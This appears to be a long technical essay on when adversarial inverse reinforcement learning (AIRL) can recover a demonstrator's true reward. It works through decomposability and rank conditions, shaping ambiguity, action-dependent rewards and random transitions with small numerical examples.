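Suppose the true reward is 1 on a single black square, the goal, and 0 elsewhere. The demonstrator has to keep moving, so it goes to the goal and then steps off and back on as often as it can. With the first pattern added, g is 0.1 on the goal, 1 on every white square and −0.9 on the other black squares. An engineer gives a new agent a "stay" action and trains it on g. Staying on the goal forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and staying on any white square is worth 10. If the agent maximises g, it will stop on a white square and never collect any true reward again. If it had been trained on the true reward, it would have gone to the goal and stayed there.

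The pattern was harmless before because the colour of the next square was fixed in advance, but it becomes harmful when the agent can control colour. More generally, when the condition fails, the undetermined part of g is safe in a new environment that preserves the old relation between the current state and the unlinked property of the next state, but can mislead an agent otherwise.

A "stay" action during training removes the ambiguity. From a white square, the demonstrator can then end up on white or black, which links the two groups. How often it stays shows how much it values its current square relative to the neighbouring ones. In many grid worlds, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, which has the same effect. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse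 values from its path through a maze should build the maze so that the mouse can stay still.

### Weak links

The theorem requires an exact optimum. Real training will only approximate one, so it matters how much small errors in the score can grow.

Cao and colleagues note that this depends on how well conditioned the equations are, meaning how much they can amplify an error in the data. For example, suppose "stay" is possible on only one square of the checkerboard, a white one. This satisfies the condition because the square links the white group to the black one, but the comparison between the colours then depends entirely on the demonstrator's choices in that square. If the learned log-odds of staying there are wrong by 0.1, the difference in h between white and black is wrong by 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The reward term of every white square is then wrong by about 0.21 relative to every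 black square.

If the demonstrator stays about half the time, an observer needs roughly 400 visits to that square to reduce the standard error of the log-odds to 0.1. If the demonstrator rarely goes there, a realistic set of recordings may not contain that many visits. Two worlds can both satisfy the condition and still differ greatly in how much data it takes to recover the reward.

### Do standard test environments meet the condition?

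If the world has few enough states to list, you can check the condition directly. You start with each state in its own group. Then, for each state, you merge the groups that contain its possible next states. The condition holds if a single group is left at the end.

The environments in which researchers usually test AIRL are too large for this. Fu and colleagues state that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the condition, but they give no proof. They also describe a way to construct an environment that satisfies it, which is to start with one where the agent can get from any state to any other and add a self-transition to every state. This works because each state then becomes a possible next state of itself, which links it to all its other next states. *f-IRL*, a 2020 paper on a different algorithm that relies on the same condition, calls the condition "mild" and says all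 its test environments can satisfy it. Two years later, Gleave and Toyer wrote that they had not been able to determine whether it holds in Atari games or in tasks built on MuJoCo, the physics simulator commonly used for bodies such as Ant and Half-Cheetah.

Kim and colleagues give a fast test for a related question, whether the reward is identifiable in tasks where each action has a fixed outcome and there is a deadline. They represent each task as a graph of which state-action pairs can follow which. If every pair can eventually lead to every other and the deadline is sufficiently distant, the reward is identifiable if and only if the lengths of the graph's cycles have no common factor above 1. A single state in which the agent can remain is enough to meet this condition, because remaining there is a cycle of length 1. They consider it reasonable to expect such a state in a physics simulator,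 since a body at rest may stay at rest, but they did not run the test on any benchmark.

Passing Kim and colleagues' test would not establish the decomposability condition, which is stricter. Cao and colleagues use a world with three states in which A leads to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. Its cycles have lengths 2 and 3, so it passes the test. But A is never an alternative to another next state, so it is not linked to B or C. With γ = 0.9, adding −0.9 to A's reward, 1 to B's and 0.1 to C's does not change behaviour in a task without a deadline, because the discounted additions sum to zero over each cycle. The cycle from A through B adds −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0, and the cycle from A through C and B adds −0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.

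A deadline would make the change visible in the agent's behavior. An agent in A with time to collect only one more reward after this one would now prefer B to C, because the task would end before the later return to A could cancel the bonus. In Kim and colleagues' setting, the demonstrator's behavior near the deadline helps reveal the reward. AIRL lacks this information because its policy does not depend on the time remaining.

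In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replace decomposability with a condition on the rank of a transition matrix. They say the condition can't be tested in real-world problems, where the dynamics are unknown, but they expect it to hold in most of them. For a benchmark, the dynamics are available in the simulator's code, so someone could find out whether the condition holds.

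Some common features of simulators make the condition fail. For example, if the state includes a game's frame counter, the count rises by one at every step, whatever the player does. States with different counts are therefore never linked, and g can contain any function of the count and still fit the demonstrations. This is unlikely to matter, because few changes to a game would let the player control the counter.

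Moving bodies raise a more serious problem. Take a body on a straight track, with its position x and velocity v as the state and a push u as the action. A common way to simulate it is to update the velocity first and then use the new velocity to move the body. With a time step d,

v' = v + ud

x' = x + v'd.

The push changes both x' and v', but x' − v'd always equals the old position x. Two states can therefore share a predecessor only if x − vd is the same in both, so the condition fails.

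As a result, demonstrations cannot distinguish a runner who wants to move fast from one who wants to be far along the track. Suppose the first earns vd at each step, the distance just covered, and the second earns (1 − γ)x. Since vd is the current position minus the previous one, the discounted totals of the two rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the starting state. Both rewards depend only on the state, so the first two assumptions allow both. The linear g that Fu and colleagues used for their simulated bodies can also represent both rewards whenever its inputs include position and velocity, although it could not represent a checkerboard pattern.

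The two rewards lead to the same behaviour on any straight track, even if the body has a new weight or a weaker motor. On a circular track where the position returns to zero at the finish line, an agent rewarded for speed keeps running, while one rewarded for position stops just short of the line. This calculation does not answer the question for Ant or Half-Cheetah, which have many joints and whose simulators run several physics steps for each action. In those environments, the pushes interact with the body's posture, which may link states that are unlinked in this calculation.

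## What happens if the reward term may depend on the action?

The theorem requires the reward term g to depend only on the state. If g can also depend on the action, the demonstrations narrow it down no further than they narrow down the reward.

Kang shows this with a short construction. Suppose each action has a fixed outcome, and write T(s,a) for the state that action a leads to from s. Choose any function h of the state and set

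g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γh(T(s,a)) + h(s),

where π is the demonstrator's policy. Adding the shaping term γh(T(s,a)) − h(s) cancels the last two terms and leaves log π(a|s), which is exactly the score that the discriminator needs at its optimum. Every h therefore fits the demonstrations perfectly, given the right g. The formula is also the one for Cao and colleagues' family of rewards, with h in place of the arbitrary value function, so g can be any reward in that family.

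The three rewards in the first table for the two-state world are examples, with h set to the chosen values in each row. The discriminator outputs 1/2 on every step for all three, so the training loss does not favour the true reward.

In practice, the starting values, the optimiser and any penalty on large weights determine which g is learned. econirl's *AIRL*, a documentation page for a software library that estimates rewards from recorded choices, describes a small penalty on the squares of g and h to stop them drifting in directions that do not affect behaviour. Such a penalty makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. In the two-state world with a state-action g, the smallest g and h that fit exactly give rewards of −0.34 for "switch" and −0.77 for "stay" in A, and −0.63 and −0.20 in B. This g is still mostly log π. After the two actions swap effects, an agent trained on it goes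 to B 41% of the time, compared with 38% for log π and 62% for the true reward.

Later researchers have misread the g(s,a) in Fu and colleagues' general formula. The guarantee of recovering the true reward up to a constant holds only for g(s), but *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2025) prints the split with g(s,a), calls it the state-only variant, and credits it with that guarantee.

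### Which rewards survive a change of dynamics

Fu and colleagues also give a reason for wanting a state-only reward. According to their Theorem 5.2, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be a function of the state alone.

Their proof uses a world with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. From A and B, the only action leads back to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, so the best plan is to choose a every time. A second reward comes one step earlier, giving 1 for choosing a in S, −1 for choosing b, and 0 in A and B. Their example has no discounting, so this second reward is the true reward shaped by a potential of 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, and the best plan is still to choose a.

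Then the two actions swap destinations. An agent trained on the moved reward keeps choosing a, which now takes it to B, and loses 1 of true reward each round trip. An agent trained on the true reward switches to b and gains 1 each round trip.

The theorem needs three qualifications. The first is that the true reward must itself be state-only. The paper's main text omits this condition from the theorem, but the appendix with the proof assumes it. Without this condition the theorem is false, because a true reward that depends on the action is disentangled with respect to itself under any dynamics. The theorem therefore gives no reason to believe that a demonstrator's reward is state-only.

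The theorem is also too broad as printed, because it covers rewards r'(s,a,s') that can depend on the next state. As Fu and colleagues explain earlier in the paper, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only reward leaves behaviour unchanged under all dynamics, but the new reward is not state-only. The claim holds for rewards of the form r'(s,a), which their example uses.

Finally, the result depends on which dynamics the reward must work under. The three-state world shows only that one action-dependent reward fails after one change in dynamics, which is less than the theorem claims. An environment where every action leaves the agent in its current state settles the general case for r'(s,a). If the true reward is state-only, all actions there are equally good, and a soft-optimal agent chooses them equally often. An agent trained on r' must do the same. Its future is the same whatever it does, so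 it chooses the actions equally often only if r' gives every action in a state the same reward. Hence r' cannot depend on the action.

This argument relies on a single environment, which must be in the set. An engineer who will never disconnect the controls may have a smaller set in mind, and some action-dependent rewards can be disentangled for that set. A shaped reward remains correct as long as the average potential after each action stays the same. For example, if only the starting position changes, every reward in Cao and colleagues' family still produces the right behaviour.

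### What a state-only reward cannot express

Many preferences concern what an agent does as well as the state it reaches. Suppose a person can hand over a knife handle first or blade first, and the next state includes only the fact that the other person now has the knife. Both actions have the same starting state and next state, so g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) is the same for both. State-only AIRL must therefore assign them equal probability, and no choice of g and h can fit a demonstrator who offers the handle 90% of the time.

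Both actions lead to the same state, so any shaping term adds the same amount to each. The difference between their rewards is therefore log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, for every reward in the family. The demonstrations determine this preference, but restricting the reward term to depend only on the state rules it out.

Effort causes a subtler problem. Suppose that in the two-state world, pressing "switch" reduces the demonstrator's reward by 0.5, while B is still worth 1 and A is worth 0. A soft-optimal demonstrator then goes to B 52% of the time from A and 74% of the time from B. No state-only reward can produce this difference, because it would make the agent go to B equally often from both states. The state-only reward with the highest likelihood makes the agent go to B 67% of the time and puts B 1.41 above A, instead of the true 1. This overestimate arises because the demonstrator spends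 most of its time in B, where its reluctance to press "switch" looks like a stronger preference for B.

A state-action reward can fit this behaviour, and the demonstrations partly determine it. The log-odds of "switch" against "stay" are 0.07 in A and −1.07 in B, which add up to −1. Shaping cannot change this sum, because a potential that makes the move from A to B more attractive makes the move back less attractive by the same amount. An observer therefore knows that the total reward for switching once in each state is 1 lower than for staying once in each, but not how that difference divides between the two directions. If the observer assumes that switching lowers the reward by the same amount in both directions, that amount must be 0.5, and the reward for being in B must be 1 higher than for being in A.

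Action-dependent rewards are common in economics. econirl's *Identification Boundary* lists market entry and exit, product choice, and capital investment as cases where a state-only reward cannot match the data. It warns that the policy then tends to collapse towards choosing every action equally often. In the library's test with an action-dependent reward, AIRL failed all eight numerical checks, and its policy was at a total variation distance of 0.40 from the correct one (0 means the policies are identical and 1 means they have no action in common). econirl reports a distance of 0.006 in a test where the true reward was state-only. The policy doesn't always collapse, as the example with the costly switch shows, but some misfit is inevitable, and longer training cannot remove it.

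### Recording the last action in the state

The person who builds the model chooses what the state includes. If it includes the agent's last action, a state-only reward can penalize that action one step late. The penalty must be 1/γ times as large to offset the extra step of discounting. If the penalty also depends on where the agent was when it acted, the state must include that too.

This restores the missing preferences, but it can break the decomposability condition. The original two-state world satisfies the condition, but the enlarged model does not. The enlarged model has four states: A after "stay", A after "switch", B after "stay" and B after "switch". From A, the agent can next be in A after "stay" or B after "switch". From B, it can next be in B after "stay" or A after "switch". These two pairs share no state, so the links divide the four states into two groups, according to where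 the agent was one step earlier.

As a result, g can include u(previous place) − γu(current place) for any function u and still fit the demonstrations. This is the original shaping ambiguity, delayed by one step. The full ambiguity is present whenever the current state and the last action determine the previous state. A state-only reward in the enlarged model can then represent every state-action reward in the old one, and relabeling the states doesn't change the information in the demonstrations.

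In other environments, the ambiguity may return only in part. A corridor of four squares, where the agent can walk left or right and stays in place when it walks into an end wall, satisfies the condition. Once the state includes the last action, the reachable states form two groups. Walking left leads to the first square from both the first and the second, and walking right leads to the fourth from both the third and the fourth. These overlaps link states within each group but don't link the two groups to each other.

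If the buttons in the two-state world were "go to A" and "go to B", and each worked from either state, the condition would still hold. Including the last action in the state would then add no information, since an agent in A must have pressed "go to A". Nobody could tell a dislike of that button from a dislike of being in A, and the enlarged model would be no more expressive than the original.

### The cost in the imitation benchmark

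Fu and colleagues ran both versions of AIRL on four simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, and scored the resulting policies by the true reward in the training environment. Each score is a mean over five runs.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator over whole trajectories | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
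| AIRL, state-action g | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only g | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |
| Random actions | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

The last entry, the score for random actions on Half-Cheetah, is −988.4 in one version of Fu and colleagues' table. At least one text version of the paper omits the minus sign, which would make state-only AIRL look worse than random actions.

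The tasks have different scales, so the scores here are rescaled to put random actions at 0 and the expert at 100 on each task. Restricting the reward term to states lowers AIRL's score from 101 to 67 on Half-Cheetah, from 82 to 73 on Ant, from 95 to 91 on Pendulum and from 99 to 97 on Swimmer. The drop is large only on Half-Cheetah.

Fu and colleagues don't discuss this drop. One possible cause is that designers of such tasks often subtract a penalty for motor force from the reward, which a state-only g cannot represent directly. Another is that the state-only discriminator never receives the action as an input to f. It has to recognise a good action from its effect on the next state, which may be harder to learn even if the true reward is state-only. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, and without any measure of the spread between runs, the small gaps on Pendulum and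 Swimmer may be noise.

### Reasons to keep the action

The ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment, and a g that depends on both state and action has the advantage of always being able to fit the behaviour.

The ambiguity is also harmless for some predictions about new conditions. Rawat and Rust point to work in economics showing that behaviour can determine the answers to certain "what if" questions even when it doesn't determine the reward. Suppose that in the original two-state world, where switching carries no penalty, a government pays 0.5 for every switch. The demonstrator then leaves A 72% of the time, up from 62%. Adding 0.5 to the "switch" entries of log π gives the same 72%, because the dynamics are unchanged and log π still differs from the true reward only by shaping. An economist can therefore use an entangled reward to predict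 the effect of a subsidy, as long as the subsidy doesn't change where actions lead.

Some recent methods let the reward depend on the action and add a different constraint. Silue and colleagues learn a state-action score with no separate potential, partly because separating reward from shaping requires the actual next state, which may be unavailable when information is hidden or there is no simulator. They train on poker and standard control tasks, and add two supervised losses. The first pushes the policy towards the demonstrator's recorded actions. The second penalises the squared difference between the learned score and the environment's true rewards on the demonstrated steps, if those rewards were recorded.

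They report faster and more stable learning than with AIRL, but neither loss solves the problem of inferring the reward. The recorded actions add no information that AIRL doesn't already use. The recorded rewards do, but they are what IRL is supposed to find. Fitting them also conflicts with the adversarial loss, which is lowest when the score equals log π. In the two-state world, the loss on recorded rewards would push the score for "stay" in B towards 1, while the adversarial loss would push it towards −0.474.

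Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead restrict the state-action reward to a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, so only the weights are unknown. For each environment, they work out which changes in the weights would affect the demonstrator's behaviour. They ignore any apparent evidence in the data about other changes, since it can only be sampling noise.

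How much ambiguity remains depends on the features. If the only features in the two-state world are being in B and pressing "switch", they cannot express any shaping term, so the demonstrations determine both weights. Using only these features amounts to the earlier assumption that switching carries the same penalty in both directions. With a separate feature for each of the four combinations of state and action, the demonstrations again fit the whole family of rewards. Villin and colleagues therefore also collect demonstrations under several dynamics, choosing the most informative environments. In their experiments, this choice reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of up to five compared with the baselines.

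Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, extend AIRL to people who decide whether to continue with a serial or a course and incur a cost each time they continue. Because that cost depends on the action, a state-only reward would not capture it. Lee, Sudhir and Wang keep the action-dependent reward and, according to econirl, make it identifiable by fixing in advance the reward of one action and the reward in the state people enter when they quit for good.

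## Does the result survive when actions have random outcomes?

The proof that g equals the true reward assumes that each action in each state has one fixed outcome. Many real actions have random outcomes because wheels slip on wet floors and other drivers brake without warning. This randomness causes two separate problems. First, AIRL's score may be unable to match the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, which is a fault of the method. Second, the demonstrations may not determine a state-only reward even when all the states are linked, and a better method can't fix that without further information.

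### A score that depends on luck

With random outcomes and a state-only reward, AIRL's score has to equal the soft advantage r(s) + γE[V(s')|s,a] − V(s), where the average is over the possible next states s'. The soft advantage depends only on the state and the action, whereas AIRL's score, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), also varies with the next state and depends on the action only through it. Kang points out that an exact match may therefore not exist.

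Suppose the buttons in the two-state world become unreliable, so that each one works as labeled 90% of the time and does the opposite 10% of the time. B is still worth 1 more than A in reward and soft value. Pressing "switch" in A now gives a 90% chance of landing in B, and pressing "stay" gives a 10% chance. The demonstrator's log-probabilities for the two buttons therefore differ by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it presses "switch" about 60% of the time.

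| Button pressed in A | Where the agent lands | Score the discriminator needs | Score from the true reward and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "switch" | B (90%) | −0.513 | −0.463 |
| "switch" | A (10%) | −0.513 | −0.963 |
| "stay" | A (90%) | −0.913 | −0.963 |
| "stay" | B (10%) | −0.913 | −0.463 |

AIRL gives a step from A to B the same score whichever button the agent pressed. The discriminator requires a score of −0.513 if the agent pressed "switch" and −0.913 if it pressed "stay", so no choice of g and h fits both.

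Fu and colleagues suggest that in such environments the score can be viewed as a single-sample estimate of the soft advantage. The last column supports this reading. For "switch", 0.9 × −0.463 + 0.1 × −0.963 is −0.513, so the true reward and values give a score that is right on average. But AIRL fits its score by logistic regression, which doesn't in general select scores that are right on average. If the policy already copies the demonstrator perfectly, the best-fitting g puts B only 0.63 above A. A policy trained on that g would head for B less often than the demonstrator does, so training doesn't stop there. The policy and the discriminator both stop changing only when the policy heads for B about 57% of the time and g puts B about 0.72 above A. More data or longer training would not close the gap.

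The demonstrations contain enough information to recover the correct difference in reward. An observer who has counted how often each button works knows that the difference in log-probability, 0.4, must equal 0.5 × 0.8 × (V(B) − V(A)). The differences in value and reward are therefore both 1. AIRL fails to recover this difference in reward because of the form of its score.

### Equal averages, unequal errors

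Now suppose that the score only has to be right on average, and that some method achieves this in every state for every action. With Δ again for the error in h and δ for the error in g, Kang subtracts the true soft advantage from the average score and gets

γE[Δ(s')|s,a] = Δ(s) − δ(s).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the average error must be the same after every action. The individual errors that make up those averages can still differ.

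The result can fail in a world with three states, x, y and z. From every state, action a leads to x or z with probability 1/2 each, and action b leads to y. Any state can therefore follow any other or itself, so all three are linked and the decomposability condition holds. Let the error Δ be 1 in x, 0 in y and −1 in z. The average error is (1 − 1)/2 = 0 after a, and it is also 0 after b. The equation then gives δ = Δ, so adding 1 to the reward of x and subtracting 1 from the reward of z changes no behaviour. The two changes cancel on average because a leads to x and z equally often.

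Suppose γ is 0.9 and the true reward is 1 in y and 0 elsewhere. The table compares the true reward with two others that fit the demonstrations equally well, before and after the environment changes so that a always leads to x.

| Reward in x, y, z | Probability of b, original world | Probability of b, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 (true) | 71% | 71% |
| 1, 1, −1 | 71% | 50% |
| 2, 1, −2 | 71% | 29% |

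All three rewards depend only on the state. But the second and third produce the wrong behaviour once the agent can reach x without risking z, so they are not disentangled.

This contradicts Theorem 5.1 of Fu and colleagues, in which they claim that a state-only reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics if it produces the right behaviour in an environment that meets the decomposability condition. The theorem doesn't require fixed outcomes, although their claim about AIRL's g does. In the proof, they correctly derive that the two rewards differ by γE[f(s')] − f(s) for every action, where f is a function of the state. They then conclude that "all successor states from s must have the same potential". This doesn't follow, because only the average of f over the successor states has to be the same for every action. In the example, f is −1 in x, 0 in y and 1 in z, which satisfies the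 equation but isn't constant.

In this world, AIRL can fit the demonstrations exactly because the agent reaches x or z only by choosing a, and y only by choosing b. The score must be the same whether a leads to x or to z, so h(x) = h(z) and therefore g(x) = g(z). AIRL thus recovers the true reward in the first row of the table. If the true reward were the one in the third row, the demonstrations would be identical and AIRL would still return the reward in the first row. It therefore treats the demonstrator as indifferent between x and z even when the demonstrator prefers one of them.

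### How much variety the dynamics need

For the demonstrations to fix the reward, the dynamics must be rich enough that only a constant Δ has the same average after every action. Kang calls this a completeness condition. Cao and colleagues had already proved that it is exactly what is needed. Choose one action a₀ as a reference, and for every state s and every other action a write down the equation

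E[Δ(s')|s,a] = E[Δ(s')|s,a₀].

Suppose a state-only reward can explain the behaviour. Then the demonstrations determine that reward up to a constant if and only if the constant functions are the only functions that satisfy all these equations.

When actions have random outcomes, linked states are not enough to separate reward from shaping, because chance can link two states that the demonstrator cannot choose between. Cao and colleagues mention the most extreme case, a world with only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward. Cao and colleagues criticise Fu and colleagues for not stating precisely what role actions play in the decomposability condition.

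Cao and colleagues also give a simpler test that covers many cases. For each state, it compares the number of possible next states with the size of the largest set of actions whose next-state probabilities are linearly independent, meaning that none can be written as a weighted sum of the others, with positive or negative weights. If the two numbers are equal in every state, the old result holds again, and the reward is identified if and only if all the states are linked. The world with x, y and z fails the test because it has three possible next states but only two actions. It would pass with an added action that leads to x 90% of the time and to z 10% of the time, because the average errors after this action and after a could be equal only if the errors in x and z were equal.

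A world can fail this simpler test and still determine the reward, because comparisons made in different states can jointly constrain it. Suppose action a leads to x with probability 0.6 when the agent is in x and 0.5 elsewhere. The demonstrator still has two actions and three possible next states. But 0.6Δ(x) + 0.4Δ(z) and 0.5Δ(x) + 0.5Δ(z) must now both equal Δ(y), so the errors in x and z must again be equal.

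The same effect explains how randomly generated worlds can succeed. Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on worlds with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities, and reported that the state-only version recovered the reward. Four actions can't have independent probabilities over 16 possible next states, so the simpler test fails. But comparing three actions with a reference action in each of the 16 states gives 48 equations for the 16 unknown values of Δ. Any constant Δ solves them, so at most 15 of the equations can be independent, and 15 are enough to ensure that Δ is constant. With random probabilities, fewer than 15 would be independent only by coincidence. The demonstrations therefore contain the necessary information, but the first problem remains, because a score based on sampled next states still can't fit exactly when several actions can lead to the same state.

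Designed environments are less varied than random ones, because actions tend to work the same way everywhere. The world with x, y and z has three equations for three unknowns, but they are all the same equation. A larger example is a ring of ten squares, coloured alternately white and black, on which an agent can step back, stay or step forward. After each action, wind carries it one more square forward half the time. Neighbouring squares are possible outcomes of the same action, so all the squares are linked. There are 20 equations for 10 unknowns, but only 8 are independent, and fixing Δ up to a constant requires 9 independent equations.

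The missing equation concerns colour. Whatever the agent does, it lands on white half the time and black half the time. Adding any number to the reward of every white square and subtracting it from the reward of every black one therefore leaves behaviour unchanged. On the checkerboard without wind, a "stay" action removed this kind of ambiguity, but here the agent already has one and it doesn't help. If the wind drops, the agent can choose which colour to land on, and an agent trained on the wrong one of these rewards may settle on a white square even though the demonstrator had no reason to.

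If a world only just satisfies the condition, recovering the reward requires very accurate data. Suppose that a leads from x to x with probability 0.51, instead of the 0.6 above. The reward is still determined in principle. But if the estimated log-odds of the two actions in x are wrong by 0.1, and those in the other states are exact, the difference between h(x) and h(z) is wrong by 0.1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 11, while the true rewards in the example differ by only 1.

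An observer may also be able to use Cao and colleagues' equations to estimate the reward without an adversary. The observer would estimate the policy and the dynamics by counting, solve linear equations for the value function, and compute the reward from it, as in the calculation for the unreliable buttons. If no value function satisfies all the equations, because of sampling error or because the true reward isn't quite state-only, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible. This method needs an estimate of the dynamics, which AIRL was designed to do without.

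### A condition on the average transition

The rank condition that Zhang and colleagues put in place of decomposability starts by averaging the dynamics over the demonstrator's choices. Their matrix P has one row and one column for each state, and its entries are

P(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) p(s'|s,a),

where p gives the probabilities of the next states and π is the optimal policy for the true reward. P therefore describes how the demonstrator moves from state to state, without recording which action it took. Their condition is that the rank of P − I is one less than the number of states, where I is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of independent rows, so the condition says that only constant functions f satisfy f(s) = E[f(s')] when the demonstrator chooses the actions. This is true whenever the demonstrator can eventually get from any state to any other.

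The world with x, y and z meets the rank condition, yet the demonstrations don't determine its reward. With the true reward from the table, each row of P is 14.5% for x, 71% for y and 14.5% for z. Since the rows are identical, the average of f over the next state is the same from every state, and f can equal that average everywhere only if f is constant. The rank is therefore 2, as the condition requires. A connected world with a single action also meets the condition, as does the checkerboard, where the demonstrations don't determine the reward even when actions have fixed outcomes.

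The condition is also not necessary, although Zhang and colleagues say it is. Their example has three states. The agent can never leave either of the outer two, and from the middle one it moves to each of the three with probability 1/3. The rank of P − I is 1 instead of 2, so they conclude that AIRL cannot extract a disentangled reward. Whether that is right depends on what the actions do. Suppose the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different state. If a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses them equally often, we can infer that all three states have the same value, which determines a state-only reward up to a constant. But if every action in the middle state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3, the demonstrator's choices reveal nothing about the reward. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

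The derivation goes wrong when it averages over actions, because the information about the reward is in the comparisons between actions. Averaging replaces these comparisons with one equation per state, (γP − I)f = b, where b is the unknown error in the reward. Zhang and colleagues then study the solutions with b = 0, which assumes that the learned reward is already correct, and find that they are constant as γ approaches 1. But for any γ below 1, γP − I is invertible, so every possible error b has a matching f and the averaged equation doesn't rule out any error.

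P is unknown in most real problems, so *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how often the condition would hold if P were random. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) draw each row of P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats all possible sets of next-state probabilities as equally likely. They then study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches or shrinks different directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. One is always zero because each row of P adds up to 1. They prove that, with high probability, all the others are within about |S|^(−1/4) of 1, where |S| is the number of states. For 2,500 states that is about 0.14, up to a factor that grows very slowly. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern.

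They conclude that the dynamics are rarely the reason AIRL's rewards transfer badly, and look for the cause in the reinforcement learning algorithm instead. Demonstrations probably do determine the reward in worlds drawn this way, but for a different reason from the one they give. If each action has its own random transition matrix, Cao and colleagues' equations are almost certain to have only constant solutions, as in the worlds with 16 states.

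But such a matrix describes a world in which the agent can jump from any state to any other in one step, with a probability of roughly 1/|S| each. Zhang and colleagues extend their proof to worlds where some transitions are impossible, such as those blocked by walls, but only if these affect a small number of states. In their simulations, the singular values move away from 1 as a barrier gets wider. In a maze where the agent moves one square at a time, nearly every entry in every row is zero. The random-matrix argument therefore doesn't cover the environments people usually test AIRL in, and the condition it supports would not establish identification there anyway.

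### Replacing the next state with a prediction

The first problem, a score that depends on luck, has a more direct remedy. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, learn a model of the dynamics alongside the reward and use it to average over the possible next states. Their score is

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γE[h(s')|s,a] − h(s),

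where R is the reward term and the average comes from the learned model. They call this transition-aware shaping. If the model is accurate, the score no longer depends on where the agent happened to land, and it can equal the soft advantage exactly. With the unreliable buttons, it would give −0.513 for "switch" in A and −0.913 for "stay", as the discriminator needs.

Zhan and colleagues also use the model to generate artificial experience for training the policy, and they reuse old data, which AIRL mostly doesn't. They tested the method on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, both with and without random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to the agent's interactions. The table gives some of the scores, including Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. In each of these tasks, AIRL trained for ten million steps and the new method for one million.

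| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | AIRL | Transition-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, with noise | 10 | 1,567 | 464 | 889 |
| Half-Cheetah, with noise | 1,000 | 1,114 | 709 | 1,163 |
| Walker2d, with noise | 10 | 3,109 | 1,171 | 2,509 |
| Walker2d, with noise | 1,000 | 3,269 | 3,051 | 3,498 |
| Half-Cheetah, no noise | 1,000 | 13,499 | 3,238 | 6,510 |
| Walker2d, no noise | 1,000 | 4,521 | 3,624 | 4,397 |

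The method did best relative to AIRL when demonstrations were scarce. It also outscored an image-based version of AIRL in two Atari games where the simulator sometimes repeats the agent's last action at random. In BattleZone it scored 14,400, compared with 1,200 for AIRL and 22,300 for the expert. In Space Invaders it scored 323, compared with 148 for AIRL and 446 for the expert.

It is hard to credit the new shaping term for all of this gain, because the method also scores twice as high as AIRL on Half-Cheetah without noise. When outcomes are fixed, the average of h(s') is just h(s'), so an accurate model would make the shaping term the same as AIRL's. The artificial experience and the reuse of old data probably explain much of the gain there, and they would help in the noisy tasks too. Zhan and colleagues report that removing either the new shaping or the model-based policy training hurts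 performance.

They also prove a bound on how far errors in the model can distort the reward. For every reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics, there is one that explains the expert under the learned dynamics and differs from it by at most γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max, where γ is the discount factor, |S| is the number of states, ε is the model's error and R_max is the largest possible reward. The bound shrinks to zero as the model improves, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, 100 states and a model error of 0.01, it is 99 times the largest possible reward. It also guarantees only that a nearby reward exists among those that fit, not that training will find it.

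Zhan and colleagues take their scores in the noisy tasks as a sign that the method recovers the reward more closely. But the scores measure how well the policy performs in the environment where it was trained, and a policy trained on an entangled reward can perform just as well there. Kang argues on theoretical grounds that averaging over the next state fixes the fit but does not make the reward identifiable. The equation left after averaging is the same one that allowed unequal errors with equal averages, so the dynamics must still be rich enough to rule those errors out.

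In the world with x, y and z, AIRL's sampled score forced x and z to have the same reward. The repair removes this restriction. With the averaged score and a state-only reward term, all three rewards in the earlier table fit perfectly, and the networks' starting values would determine which one training finds. Zhan and colleagues' reward term also depends on the action, so it can be any reward in Cao and colleagues' original family, whatever the dynamics.

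## Do the learned rewards work in changed environments?

A good score in the training environment cannot show that g is free of shaping, because an entangled reward leads to the same behaviour there. In a transfer test, researchers change the dynamics, train a new agent from scratch on the learned reward, and score it by the true reward, which they know because they wrote it. They also train an agent on the true reward in the changed environment to see what score is possible.

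### The original tests

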